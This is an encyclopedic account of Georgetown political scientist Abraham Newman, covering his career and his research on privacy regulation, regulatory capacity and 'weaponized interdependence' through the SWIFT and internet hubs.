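# Abraham Newman: His Career and His Work on Power in Global Economic Networks

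## Education, university posts and main research

Abraham L. Newman is an American political scientist and a professor in the Edmund A. Walsh School of Foreign Service and the Department of Government at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. He studies how economic ties between countries become sources of political power. Outside political science, he is known mostly for the term "weaponized interdependence", which he coined with Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. It means a state's use of its authority over the hubs of global economic networks to spy on or coerce others. Officials and scholars have since applied the idea to bank sanctions, artificial intelligence and export controls on advanced computer chips.

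Newman had been publishing for well over a decade when he and Farrell set out the theory in 2019. According to the Mortara Center's *Abraham Newman*, a Georgetown staff profile, he has written more than forty peer-reviewed articles, in journals ranging from *International Organization* to *Nature*. Much of this work deals with privacy law, stock-market listings and standards for banks rather than sanctions. In it, he also worked out why only some governments' rules have influence abroad.

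### Education and posts at Georgetown

Newman graduated from Stanford University in 1996 with a bachelor's degree in international relations and a master's in international political economy. A class there on Germany as seen by its novelists and artists led him to learn German and study in the country, according to the Georgetown School of Foreign Service's *SFS Magazine 2023* (2023). After college he used a Fulbright grant to study the politics of far-right extremism. In the late 1990s he was working on his doctorate in political science at the University of California, Berkeley, near the center of the dot-com boom. The boom led him to ask what rules would govern the new information economy, especially across borders. He received his PhD in 2005 and joined the School of Foreign Service in 2006. His first book as sole author, *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), applied his question about rules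 to personal data.

He has directed two research centers at Georgetown, and biographies of him often mix them up. He first directed the Mortara Center for International Studies, which supports research across the School of Foreign Service. According to the Mortara Center's *Our Mission*, unlike the school's other centers, it has no regional or thematic focus. Its staff help faculty carry out and publish research, give students research opportunities and bring findings to policymakers. Newman succeeded Kathleen McNamara as director and served until the summer of 2022. The Mortara Center's *Mortara Welcomes Elizabeth N. Saunders as Director* (2022) introduced his successor on July 6 that year. Some author pages, including Lawfare's *Abraham L. Newman*, still list him as the Mortara Center's director.

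Newman now directs Georgetown's BMW Center for German and European Studies, whose faculty research modern Europe and teach a master's degree in European studies. The center opened in 1990 with a ten-year grant from the German government, and in 1996 the carmaker BMW gave Georgetown $10 million to support it after that grant ran out. Newman became director between January 2024, when Katrin Sieg signed the center's *Director's Message* (2024) as director, and January 23, 2025, when its *Faculty News* published an interview with him as director about Europe and the second Trump administration. A more recent biography, *Abraham Newman*, from Georgetown's environmental institute, Earth Commons, also lists him as director and mentions his newest concept, "neo-royalism", which he developed with the political scientist Stacie Goddard to describe a world order driven by the interests of personalist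 leaders and their circles.

Newman also holds the John Powers Chair at the School of Foreign Service. He was chair of the European Union Studies Association in January 2019. He co-convenes a faculty research group on business and trade at Georgetown, part of an initiative for US-China dialogue, according to Georgetown University's *Abraham Newman*.

In 2020 Newman and McNamara founded the Global Political Economy Project, with funding from the Open Society Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. They wanted scholars to ask how globalization was unfolding and with what consequences, rather than how much of it was occurring. The project ran a speaker series on the digital economy and national security in 2021 and 2022, held a workshop on European industrial policy in Italy in April 2023, and supported 21 doctoral students as research fellows over five years. Its first phase has ended. In the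 Mortara Center's *The Global Political Economy Project at Five*, Newman judged that its agenda "has been mainstreamed". As a founder, he may overstate the project's influence, but governments' return to tariffs and industrial policy in those years did push other scholars toward the same questions.

Newman spent the 2022–23 academic year on sabbatical in Germany. He won the American Academy in Berlin's Berlin Prize, a residential fellowship for American scholars, writers and artists, and was the academy's Richard C. Holbrooke Fellow for spring 2023. His project there was about how targets and bystanders respond to economic coercion, whereas his work on sanctions had usually focused on how a powerful state coerces others. He planned fieldwork on European reactions, and joint work with research teams at two Berlin universities, the Hertie School and the Freie Universität, on how the German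 government had helped to devise its own response and Europe's. The academy also expected him to travel to Brussels and other European capitals to meet policymakers.

Newman's other prizes have gone to books he wrote with colleagues. On the *About* page of his website, he lists two awards for *Of Privacy and Power* (2019), written with Farrell: the Palmer Civil Liberties Prize of the Chicago-Kent College of Law and a best-book award from the International Studies Association. *Voluntary Disruptions* (2018), written with Elliot Posner, received honorable mentions from the International Studies Association and the American Political Science Association. *Underground Empire* (2023), in which he and Farrell presented their theory to general readers, won the bronze medal in the Council on Foreign Relations' Arthur Ross book award.

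### Interdependence and hubs

Newman's field, international political economy, is the study of how politics and markets shape each other across borders. Researchers in the field ask who writes the rules for trade, money and information, who gains from those rules, and what a government can do when its firms are subject to another government's rules.

Countries are interdependent when they rely on one another for money, goods or information, so that breaking the tie would harm them. The harm need not be equal. For example, a country that sells gas to another through a pipeline might find new customers within months, while the buyer would need years to build another supply route. Both would suffer from a break, but the buyer would suffer far more. The side that would suffer less has leverage over the other, a point Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made central to the field in *Power and Interdependence*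 (1977).

That picture involves two countries and one tie, but much of the modern economy runs through networks with thousands of members, where the pattern of ties matters as much as the balance within any one of them. A hub is a point in a network with far more connections than most others, through which much of the traffic must pass. Hubs form because they reduce the number of connections needed. If 1,000 banks want to exchange payment messages, linking every pair directly would take 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, lines, while linking each bank to a common exchange takes only 1,000. But a bank that loses its line to the exchange is cut off from all 999 other banks, rather than from the one partner it would lose with a direct line.

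Newman told the Georgetown School of Foreign Service that American sanctions once worked by denying a country such as Cuba or Iran access to the American market. He said the United States now also tries to manipulate global networks, which it can do because they have chokepoints.

A government can draw power from a hub or a large market only if it has jurisdiction, which is legal authority over a person, firm or place, and agencies able to use that authority. A country might host the busiest exchange in the world and gain no power from it if no law let officials give the exchange orders.

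### Research with Zysman, Posner and Kalyanpur

Throughout his research with co-authors other than Farrell, Newman studies this gap between having an economic position and being able to use it. Scholars often measure a state's power over foreign firms by the size of its market, reasoning that firms will accept a lot to keep selling there. Newman and his co-authors agree that size matters, but add that domestic laws, regulators and political organization determine how much of that potential a government can turn into influence abroad.

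The earliest of these works is *How Revolutionary Was the Digital Revolution?*, a 2006 volume on how different countries adapted to digital technology, which Newman edited with John Zysman, a political scientist at Berkeley. Zysman and Newman found that the technology confronted countries with similar problems but left them room to choose different answers. Many people at the time had expected the internet and cheap computing to push all rich economies toward one model, probably the American one. Firms everywhere could now split production into stages and spread them around the world, but how a country used this ability depended on political choices, such as how to open telephone markets to competition or who could own and trade information. The evidence is a set of case studies, which are better suited to showing that countries differed than to showing how much each institution mattered.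 The volume also explains more about why national rules differed than about which country's rules would prevail when they conflicted.

Such collisions became Newman's main subject. He and Sarah Kaczmarek studied an early example, involving bribery, in *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011). American law forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, and American prosecutors apply the ban to many foreign companies as well. Many other governments had passed similar bans but done little to enforce them. Kaczmarek and Newman found that countries where the United States had applied its law were far more likely to start enforcing their own. The size of the American market could not explain this difference, since it was the same for every country.

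*Voluntary Disruptions*, which Newman wrote with Posner, a political scientist at Case Western Reserve University, is about "soft law", meaning international standards that governments follow without any legal duty to do so. Finance has many such standards. For example, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, publishes standards for how much capital banks should keep to absorb losses, but no court can punish a country that ignores them. One common view is that such standards only help regulators to coordinate. Another is that they record what the most powerful states wanted anyway, and so have little effect of their own.

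Newman and Posner disagree with both views and identify two ways soft law changes politics. The first is "legitimacy claims". Once a standard exists, people who favor a reform at home can present it as accepted international practice, and their opponents have to explain why their country should be an exception. The second is "arena expansion". International committees that write standards become worth lobbying, so business associations that can organize at that level gain influence relative to those that operate only in national capitals. Newman and Posner find that, over time, these two processes change what American and European authorities ask for in later negotiations, even though their governments were strong enough to disregard the voluntary standards. The effect is hard to isolate because the 2008 financial crisis also changed what regulators wanted over the same period, but the crisis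 alone would not explain why reformers chose standards that already existed.

Newman's 2019 article with the political scientist Nikhil Kalyanpur, *Mobilizing Market Power*, tests the general claim most directly because it follows individual companies. It concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act imposed expensive new duties on companies listed on American exchanges, including foreign ones. A foreign company could pay to comply or delist its shares from the American market. If only market size mattered, most companies should have stayed, regardless of their home country, because the American market was the world's largest source of capital.

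Kalyanpur and Newman expected the choice to depend also on where else a company could raise money. The European Union had been harmonizing the rules of its members' stock markets, so that a company could raise money across much of Europe under one set of requirements. They use the term "jurisdictional expansion" for a political authority's extension of common rules over markets that were formerly separate. Using data on individual firms, they found that companies from the European Union were substantially more likely than other foreign companies to leave the American market after the act. By joining existing markets together, European lawmakers had weakened the pressure that American lawmakers could put on European firms, even though Europe's savers and investors had not suddenly become richer.

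The economists Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz offered a rival explanation in *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (2010). They argued that companies left mainly because they no longer needed outside money to grow, and that the cost of the new law mattered less. If European companies had fewer plans to expand than others, they would have left in greater numbers whatever the European Union had done. But the two explanations overlap more than they conflict, because a company's need for American investors depends partly on how easily it can find investors at home, and common European rules made that easier.

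## How European privacy rules gained force abroad

In the 1990s American companies led the world in computing and the internet, yet other countries copied Europe's rules on personal data. In *Protectors of Privacy* (2008), Newman tries to explain why. He sorts national laws into two types. A comprehensive law applies the same principles to companies and government offices, and an independent public agency, called a data privacy authority, enforces them. A limited law covers the government and perhaps a few industries, and leaves other companies to regulate themselves. Western European countries moved toward comprehensive laws, while the United States kept limited ones.

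American officials campaigned abroad against the European approach, with little success. In *Even Giants Need a Club*, Bach and Newman (2005) counted nearly thirty countries on five continents that had followed European standards. Seven, including Japan, Canada and Australia, had abandoned the American approach.

The popular explanation that Europeans care more about privacy because they remember fascism fits Germany but not southern Europe. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, describes it as the prevalent cultural account. When negotiations on a European law began in 1990, Italy, Greece, Spain and Portugal had all been dictatorships within living memory, but none had a general privacy law. Sweden, which had no such history, had passed one in 1973.

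### From national regulators to the directive of 1995

Newman's own explanation begins in the 1970s, when governments and large companies started to keep their records on mainframe computers. Businesses often opposed comprehensive privacy rules. Fogarty (2009), in *Review of Protectors of Privacy*, reports that Newman compared the United States, France and Germany, and found that businesses had more chances to stop them in countries with more "veto points", the stages at which opponents can block a law.

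France passed its comprehensive law in 1978, after a scandal. According to Bignami (2005), in *Transgovernmental Networks vs. Democracy*, *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, known as Safari, to link official databases by giving every citizen a single identification number. The government then set up a commission, and the law followed. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies but not most private companies. Three countries are too few to isolate the effect of veto points. Whatever caused the choices of the 1970s, they mattered later because they left several European countries with expert regulators and the United States with none.

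These authorities had their own budgets and professional staff. Many could investigate complaints and stop companies from sending personal data abroad. In one case the French authority blocked Fiat's French subsidiary from sending employee records to headquarters in Italy, which had no privacy law. The authority allowed the transfer only after both parts of the company signed a contract promising to respect French law.

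Newman argues that the authorities used this power to put pressure on the whole of Europe. If regulators in France or Germany could cut off data to countries without privacy laws, companies could not count on a single European market, so common rules appealed even to people who disliked privacy regulation. The authorities also knew one another and lobbied together. In 1995 the European Union adopted a directive that required every member state to pass a comprehensive privacy law and set up an independent authority.

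In *Building Transnational Civil Liberties*, Newman (2008) tests this account against the two standard theories of European integration. Liberal intergovernmentalism treats European laws as bargains among national governments, which mostly pursue the interests of their leading industries. Neofunctionalism holds that the initiative comes from European institutions and from businesses that trade across borders and want common rules. The history of the directive fits neither theory well, because the European Commission (the Union's executive), powerful member states and industry all resisted it. Fogarty names Germany and Britain among the governments that did not support it at first. Newman therefore credits the regulators, who had expertise, legal authority delegated by their governments, and ties to their counterparts in other countries.

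Bignami's research, published before the book, complicates this. She obtained records of the governments' negotiations, including minutes from at least twenty-five meetings of civil servants, and found little concern that differing privacy laws would interrupt trade. The literature contained only three well-known cases of a blocked data transfer, one involving Fiat and two from Sweden to Britain. Governments disagreed so sharply about privacy that the final text left them wide discretion. France, which had strict rules of its own, secured the removal of the Commission's general power to write detailed rules. Britain abstained from the final vote.

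Her evidence is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Newman's account, in which governments gave way because they feared losing the single market, but it is compatible with a weaker version. All three blocked transfers were to countries with no privacy law, and the governments agreed only that every member should have one. A threat to block data would have pushed them toward that agreement but had little effect on the details they kept disputing. The minutes begin after the Commission had published its proposal, so they cannot show why a reluctant Commission made it.

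### How the directive changed foreign laws

The directive barred companies from sending personal data to countries outside the Union that did not protect it adequately, unless an exception applied, such as the person's clear consent. The Commission could rule that a country's protection was adequate after consulting a working party of national privacy authorities. Data could then flow there from every member state.

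Such a ban influences foreigners only if they expect someone to enforce it. Bach and Newman account for this with the concept of regulatory capacity, a government's ability to write, monitor and enforce market rules. Market size determines how much a foreign company could lose by breaking the rules, and regulatory capacity determines how likely the company is to be caught and punished. Suppose exclusion from Europe would cost a company $100 million and compliance would cost $5 million. If the company sees a 1 percent chance of exclusion, its expected loss is $1 million, and it will ignore the rules. If a stronger regulator raises that chance to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to $20 million and the company will comply, even though the European market has not grown.

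Bach and Newman divide capacity into expertise, coherence (whether one body is clearly in charge) and legal power to punish. They treat the three as multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. On a hypothetical ten-point scale, an agency that scores 9, 9 and 1 has a capacity of 81, while one that scores 5 on everything has 125. In practice, they judge agencies by staffing, experience and statutes rather than numerical scores. European privacy regulators did well on all three components. In the United States, four federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy, but they barely coordinated and had no dedicated privacy officers.

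Market size, the rival explanation, fits this case poorly. In 2000 the United States accounted for about 73 percent of the world's online consumer sales and Europe for about 13 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the support for Bach and Newman's argument, because the directive also covered hotels, banks and anyone else with European customers or employees, and Europe's economy as a whole was about as large as America's. But market size doesn't explain the outcome even if the two are treated as roughly equal. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who emphasized market size, expected the world to split into competing camps when two large economies disagreed, but most rich countries joined one camp on privacy.

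A dispute over airline passenger records is even better evidence, because the United States won most of what it wanted while the two markets stayed the same size. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials demanded detailed passenger records from airlines. The directive restricted these transfers, but American customs officials could turn planes away, and the Union agreed to hand over some of the data. European regulators did win limits. American officials had at first demanded meal preferences too, which can reveal a passenger's religion.

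On Bignami's evidence, Europeans did very little to enforce their own ban. By November 2004 no member state had notified the Commission that it had blocked a transfer because a foreign country's protection was inadequate, and in 2003 the Commission complained of many unauthorized and possibly illegal transfers. Foreign governments adjusted anyway. Canada and the United States opened talks to avoid disruption to trade, and Argentina asked for a ruling on its own law. The prospect of enforcement seems to have prompted these responses, which is consistent with Bach and Newman's theory, but it also means that Europe's influence rested partly on an untested threat.

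The talks with the United States produced the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which let companies keep receiving European data if they promised to follow European-style principles. Nearly 600 companies had joined by 2004. Bach and Newman thought it might be only a matter of time before the United States adopted comprehensive rules, but twenty years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

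Business demand played a part, but mostly after the rules existed. Bach told the Global Network for Advanced Management (2018) that companies outside Europe often press their own governments for European-style laws. He said they must meet European standards for European data anyway, and giving domestic customers weaker protection is costly and looks bad. In his and Newman's account, European regulation led foreign businesses to want similar rules at home.

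Later writers disagree about how much Europe coerced other countries. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes the spread of Europe's digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" exercised through market access. Schwartz (2019), a legal scholar, found in his case studies that the requirement of adequate protection gave Europe considerable leverage, but that European officials applied it flexibly, negotiated country by country and borrowed privacy ideas from abroad. He also attributed some of the spread to the substance of the law. If foreign governments adopted European rules partly because they liked them, regulatory capacity explains less of the spread than Newman suggests.

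### The book's reception

Reviewers liked the history in *Protectors of Privacy*. Parsons called the book exemplary in its careful exposition. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew (2011) called it a "splendid defense" of stronger privacy protection and added from her own research the example of Dutch doctors who had built medical databases that restrict who can see sensitive records. Her example supports the view that strong protection is workable and desirable, but it is less relevant to Newman's claim that regulators brought such protection about.

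Fogarty praised the book too, but asked whether the argument about regulatory capacity holds outside privacy. Newman and Bach's earlier work on stock markets suggests that it does. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States persuaded much of the world to ban insider trading. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges had a ban, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. America's lead over Europe in market size was shrinking for much of that time, but European influence grew only later, after European countries had created securities regulators that had learned to work together.

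Fogarty's other doubts are stronger. Newman assumes that regulators want to protect privacy, partly from conviction and partly to defend their own authority, but Fogarty thought the book did not fully establish how strong that conviction was. He also questioned whether Europe and the United States were really the only regulatory superpowers, since China was already dictating terms to Google. Recent developments support this objection. In *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data*, Decarolis (2026) describes Beijing promoting a state-centered model of data governance while the European Union tries to simplify its own rules.

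Rossi accepts Newman's explanation of the 1995 directive but argues that it cannot explain what came next. Once every member state had a privacy law, a national authority could no longer threaten to cut off another member, so the regulators lost their strongest means of pressure, as Newman himself had noticed. In 2006 they failed to stop a European law that made telephone and internet companies store customers' communications data. Corporate lobbyists were also weakening the General Data Protection Regulation, the directive's successor, until Edward Snowden exposed American mass surveillance in June 2013. Rossi found that coverage of internet privacy in leading newspapers in five large European countries tripled, and public anger pushed the European Parliament toward stricter rules.

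### The new interdependence approach

The rivalry among officials, companies and campaigners that runs through this history became the main subject of Newman's work with Farrell. *Making Global Markets* (Farrell and Newman 2010), the introduction to a journal's special issue, borrows two ideas from the study of domestic institutions. The first is policy feedback, in which a rule creates people with a stake in keeping it, as the first privacy laws created privacy regulators. The second is sequencing, which concerns who builds an institution first. Europe's privacy authorities were already in place when the internet made international data transfers routine, so they could shape the response.

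Farrell and Newman (2014), in *Domestic Institutions Beyond the Nation-State*, named the wider body of research the "new interdependence approach". They argue that global ties also alter politics at home, whereas scholars had usually pictured each government settling its position at home and then bargaining abroad. When two countries' rules apply to the same company, groups that are losing the domestic argument can look for allies and openings in the other country. Farrell and Newman (2016), in *The New Interdependence Approach*, add that access to these openings is unequal, so some groups gain much more from them than others.

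In *Of Privacy and Power*, Farrell and Newman apply the approach to the transatlantic arguments over surveillance after September 11. They see two coalitions in these arguments, one for security and one for civil liberties, each with members on both sides of the Atlantic. Many people instead saw a contest between a Europe that cared about privacy and an America that cared about security.

### The fight over European bank data, 2006–2010

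On June 23, 2006, *The New York Times* and other American newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been searching records of international bank transfers since soon after the 2001 attacks. The records came from SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT kept copies at a data center in Virginia, where they were subject to American subpoenas.

Europeans responded to the program in different ways. The European Central Bank, which helped oversee SWIFT, had known about the program since 2002 but had not alerted the privacy authorities. Privacy International, a campaign group in London, filed complaints with regulators in more than thirty countries. In September 2006 the Belgian authority found that SWIFT had broken Belgian privacy law, and in November the working party of national authorities found that it had also broken the directive.

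The regulators could put pressure on SWIFT but had no authority over the Treasury. The European treaties also kept most security cooperation separate from market law, which included the directive. Parsons had concluded from Newman's book that privacy advocates' influence depended largely on keeping an issue within market law. In June 2007 the Treasury gave written assurances that it would use the data only against terrorism and delete unneeded data within five years. It also accepted a review by a European appointee, the French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière.

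SWIFT's own response changed the bargaining more. It planned a new data center in Switzerland, and in January 2010 it stopped copying messages between European countries to Virginia. The US Treasury could no longer obtain those messages by subpoena, so it needed Europe's consent.

European interior ministers, whose police forces received leads from the program, approved an interim agreement on November 30, 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. Germany's interior minister let it through by abstaining, although the justice minister in the same cabinet opposed it. The agreement still needed a vote in the Parliament before it could be concluded, and on February 11, 2010, the Parliament rejected it by 378 votes to 196, despite lobbying by Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state.

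Negotiators signed a revised agreement in June, and the Parliament approved it on July 8 by 484 votes to 109. Europol, the Union's police agency, would now check each American request, and a European official would monitor the Treasury's searches. The Treasury still received records in bulk and could still keep them for up to five years.

Farrell and Newman's coalitions easily explain the split between Germany's ministers and the ministers' haste to finish before the Parliament had a veto, both of which are hard to explain as a clash between a European and an American system. The Parliament's change of mind is more ambiguous. Many members cared about privacy, but they also had a new power to establish, and five months later most of them accepted fairly modest changes. The agreement is also an example of what Farrell and Newman (2015), in *The New Politics of Interdependence*, call "cross-national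 layering", in which allies in different countries build new arrangements on top of domestic institutions and gradually change those institutions. It gave Europol, a European police agency, the job of checking an American surveillance program from which European police benefited. The data protection body that supervised Europol inspected its work and reported in March 2011 that the American requests, all of which Europol had approved, were too vague to check properly.

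## Weaponized interdependence: SWIFT and the internet

After he and Farrell finished *Of Privacy and Power*, Newman remarked that nobody had written about SWIFT, although something important for geopolitics was happening there. Farrell told this story in a September 2026 conversation with the economist Paul Krugman, *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*. When Newman made the remark, Farrell was working with a statistical physicist who studied networks, and he and Newman began to write about SWIFT as a network.

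Newman exaggerated a little, since he and Farrell had covered the European dispute over SWIFT in 2015, and the political scientist Carla Norrlof (2025) lists several other forerunners. Juan Zarate, a former American security official, had explained in 2013 how governments could use financial networks against terrorists, and Robert Blackwill and Jennifer Harris had described SWIFT as a new means of imposing sanctions. But nobody had offered a general explanation of why such networks give power to some governments and not to others. Farrell and Newman published theirs, *Weaponized Interdependence*, in *International Security* in 2019.

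### How networks give states power

Farrell and Newman's argument starts with how networks grow. For example, 10 banks need 45 connections to exchange messages directly, but only 10 if they all use one hub. An eleventh bank would need 10 new connections to reach the others directly, but only one to join the hub. It will nearly always choose the hub, which makes the hub more useful to the next bank. A rival hub would need many banks to switch at about the same time, because a bank gains little from a hub that its partners do not use. Farrell and Newman therefore expect hubs to resist challengers for a long time, though not forever.

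Companies built most of these hubs to save money or dominate a market, not to help governments. Most of the hubs are in rich countries, especially the United States, because American companies led in the relevant technologies when the latest wave of globalization began.

A government with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can collect the information that flows through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalize their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Britain had both options before the First World War. London's banks and insurers gave British planners an unusually good view of world trade, and the planners intended to use Britain's near monopoly on international communications to disrupt enemy economies.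 Germany tried to avoid relying on British cables by developing wireless.

To weaponize a network, a state needs jurisdiction over the hub and suitable domestic institutions as well as a central position, a condition that Newman carried over from his work on regulatory capacity. A state might have the institutions to collect data but not to cut anyone off, or the reverse. Farrell and Newman expect that states sharing authority over a hub will have to cooperate.

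Keohane and Nye accepted that the United States looked like a hub to a first approximation, but they expected other hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink as countries on the edges connected with one another. Farrell and Newman, by contrast, expect networks to become more unequal as they grow. They also distinguish power over a hub from the power of a large market. A state that closes its market to an enemy leaves the enemy free to trade with everyone else, whereas a state that controls a hub can interfere with business between two other countries.

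The political scientist J. Dana Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, thinks this line of argument caricatures the older scholars. He points out that Keohane defined cooperation as a process that uses discord to bring about mutual adjustment, not as harmony. That criticism is fair, but the two sides do disagree about whether networks even out over time, and that is the disagreement that matters for the theory.

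### SWIFT

In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own interbank messaging system. European banks and its American competitors feared becoming dependent on it. They set up SWIFT in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. In 1977, the year of its first message, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it served more than 200 countries and some 11,000 institutions, and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

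Governments took an interest in SWIFT's data long before the attacks of September 2001. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying that it was a carrier like a telephone company and that investigators should ask the banks. Farrell told Krugman that SWIFT also resisted American subpoenas in this period by turning to friends at the US Treasury, which saw protecting the financial system from the national security agencies as part of its job.

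After the attacks the Treasury changed sides and issued subpoenas of its own. SWIFT complied, since its data center in Virginia put it within reach of US law. The Treasury could now trace payments between third countries and look for the associates of known terrorists. This history is good evidence that domestic institutions matter, because SWIFT was already a hub in the 1990s, and the change in 2001 was in what the Treasury wanted and was prepared to do.

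The chokepoint effect came a decade later. In 2010 nineteen Iranian banks and another twenty-five institutions in Iran used SWIFT. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a campaign group founded by prominent American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT accusing Iran of using the system to finance its nuclear program. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the European Union, also worried about the program, prohibited financial messaging services from dealing with the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. SWIFT's chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented".

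Regaining access to SWIFT became one of Iran's main aims in the nuclear talks, and the 2015 agreement provided for it. It is hard to say how much the cutoff contributed to the agreement, because the European Union also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012.

Farrell and Newman take the episode as a case of shared authority. They think the Europeans would probably not have acted without American pressure, and the Americans might have struggled against united European opposition. But in 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and threatened SWIFT again, and this time the European Union objected. SWIFT removed key Iranian banks anyway, saying that it was protecting the stability of the financial system. This fits poorly with the expectation that states sharing a hub must agree, and SWIFT's location in Belgium protected it less than the 2019 article implied. Newman's remarks to Krugman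 suggest a possible reason. He said that Americans sit on SWIFT's board and that governments often look for that sort of legal channel into a company.

### The internet

Internet traffic converged on a few places, although the network's designers gave it many possible routes so that data could travel around a blockage. Many people once thought those routes made the internet immune to this kind of control. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 percent of the internet traffic between continents, and when a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. Farrell and Newman also cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through northern Virginia. That estimate comes from a local magazine and deserves some caution, since they concede elsewhere that the internet has become difficult to map.

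The United States used its position to collect data extensively. Under the PRISM program, which Snowden exposed in 2013, the National Security Agency (NSA) could compel American technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It also copied traffic in bulk with the help of telephone companies such as AT&T and, without Google's consent, tapped the links Google used to synchronize data held in different countries. Michael Hayden, a former director of the agency, called it "a home game for us". European governments spied too, but they had fewer hubs on their territory and depended on what the United States was willing to share.

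The United States had less power to cut countries off from the internet than from the dollar payment system. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions, can threaten a foreign bank's access to the American banks through which it makes dollar payments. No agency had similar power to make Google or Facebook exclude a country. Since the 1990s American governments had left online business largely to regulate itself, and a 1996 law shielded companies from liability for most of what their users posted. Washington had an implicit veto over ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet domain names, but it meant the veto mainly to stop other governments from taking ICANN over, and gave it up in 2016.

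American leaders were also reluctant to cut anyone off. They thought an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies, and they wrote exceptions into the Iran sanctions so technology firms could keep offering some services there.

### What the comparison shows

The United States was central to both networks, but it used both effects in finance and only the panopticon effect on the internet. Its market size and military strength were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain this difference. Domestic institutions can explain it. The European Union also has a huge market, and SWIFT is on its territory, but the EU has no counterpart to the Office of Foreign Assets Control, and it acted against Iran's banks only after its members had agreed unanimously.

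The internet case is less conclusive than the SWIFT case. Farrell and Newman say the United States lacked both the means and the desire to use the chokepoint effect, and their evidence does not show which mattered more. One episode suggests that desire matters a good deal. Stuster recounts Natasha Tusikov's study of WikiLeaks, the group that publishes secret documents. Under American pressure, payment companies stopped serving it, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. WikiLeaks is not a state, but informal pressure had the effect there that the theory attributes to formal powers.

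Farrell and Newman call their study a "plausibility probe", a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves fuller testing. The label fits because they developed the theory partly by thinking about SWIFT, so SWIFT cannot be an independent test of it, and because both cases are mostly about one country. A fuller test would need many networks, including some in which a state controlled a hub but never exploited it.

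### How American agencies built these powers

In *Underground Empire* (2023), Newman and Farrell tell the same history with more attention to the officials and executives involved. They found no master plan behind it. After September 2001, several agencies scrambled to respond to the same crisis, and each discovered that some part of the world economy ran through places it could reach.

The political economist Krzysztof Pelc (2023) retells some of the book's details in his review, *Weaponized Plumbing*. The businesspeople who laid the first commercial internet cables and built the dollar payment system were often libertarians who wanted to escape political oversight. An early exchange for internet traffic operated from a parking garage in northern Virginia, and data centers clustered nearby because the connections were already there. Telephone companies later gave the NSA access to their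 international cables, and the agency called the landing sites "choke points" in its classified documents. The Treasury moved from tracking terrorists to isolating Iran, and then used similar methods against North Korea, Sudan, Belarus, Myanmar and Russia.

Each crisis made economic weapons easier to use again. "The ceiling of what we thought was possible has become the new floor," Newman and Farrell write. But nobody had worked out how to reverse the measures. When the Obama administration allowed European banks to deal with Iran again, many refused because they feared that Washington would change its mind, as it did in 2018. This uncertainty weakens sanctions as a bargaining tool, since a target has less reason to make concessions if the other side cannot deliver the relief it promises. Newman and Farrell want officials and scholars to develop rules for economic weapons, as an earlier generation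 did for nuclear ones.

Pelc mostly agrees with the book but thinks it exaggerates how far governments have "caged" large companies. The NSA's secret budget for 2011 set aside $394 million to pay companies for access to data, which looks to him more like a trade. Some of that money may only have covered the cost of complying. He makes a stronger point about SWIFT, where the Americans kept their access partly by sharing intelligence with European governments, whose own privacy laws limited what they could collect. That was ordinary diplomacy, which control of a hub does not explain.

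### How far the concept extends

In 2021 Farrell and Newman co-edited *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, a volume of responses to their article. In its introduction, Drezner accepts that the phenomenon is real but writes that "how real remains a matter of serious debate". He worries that commentators now call almost anything weaponized, and that officials who believe them will see threats everywhere. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, many people feared that China would exploit its position in medical supplies, but the fear proved exaggerated.

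In their reply in the same volume, *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman share the worry, writing that the term is "escaping from our original meaning". They reserve it for coercion through the networks underneath the world economy, not for denying access to a market. By that standard, a tariff or a consumer boycott doesn't count. The 2019 article had already excluded the oil market, which has enough buyers and sellers that no single point controls the trade.

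The distinction is useful, but some cases in the volume do not fit it neatly. Florian Bodamer and Kaija Schilde studied the American decision to remove Turkey from the F-35 fighter program and a German-led block on sales of the Eurofighter to Saudi Arabia. They found that governments can use even fairly balanced networks to coerce, but at a higher cost to themselves. Moving production of the F-35 parts made in Turkey was likely to cost more than $1.5 billion. If they are right, governments can coerce without a dominant hub, though having one makes coercion cheaper.

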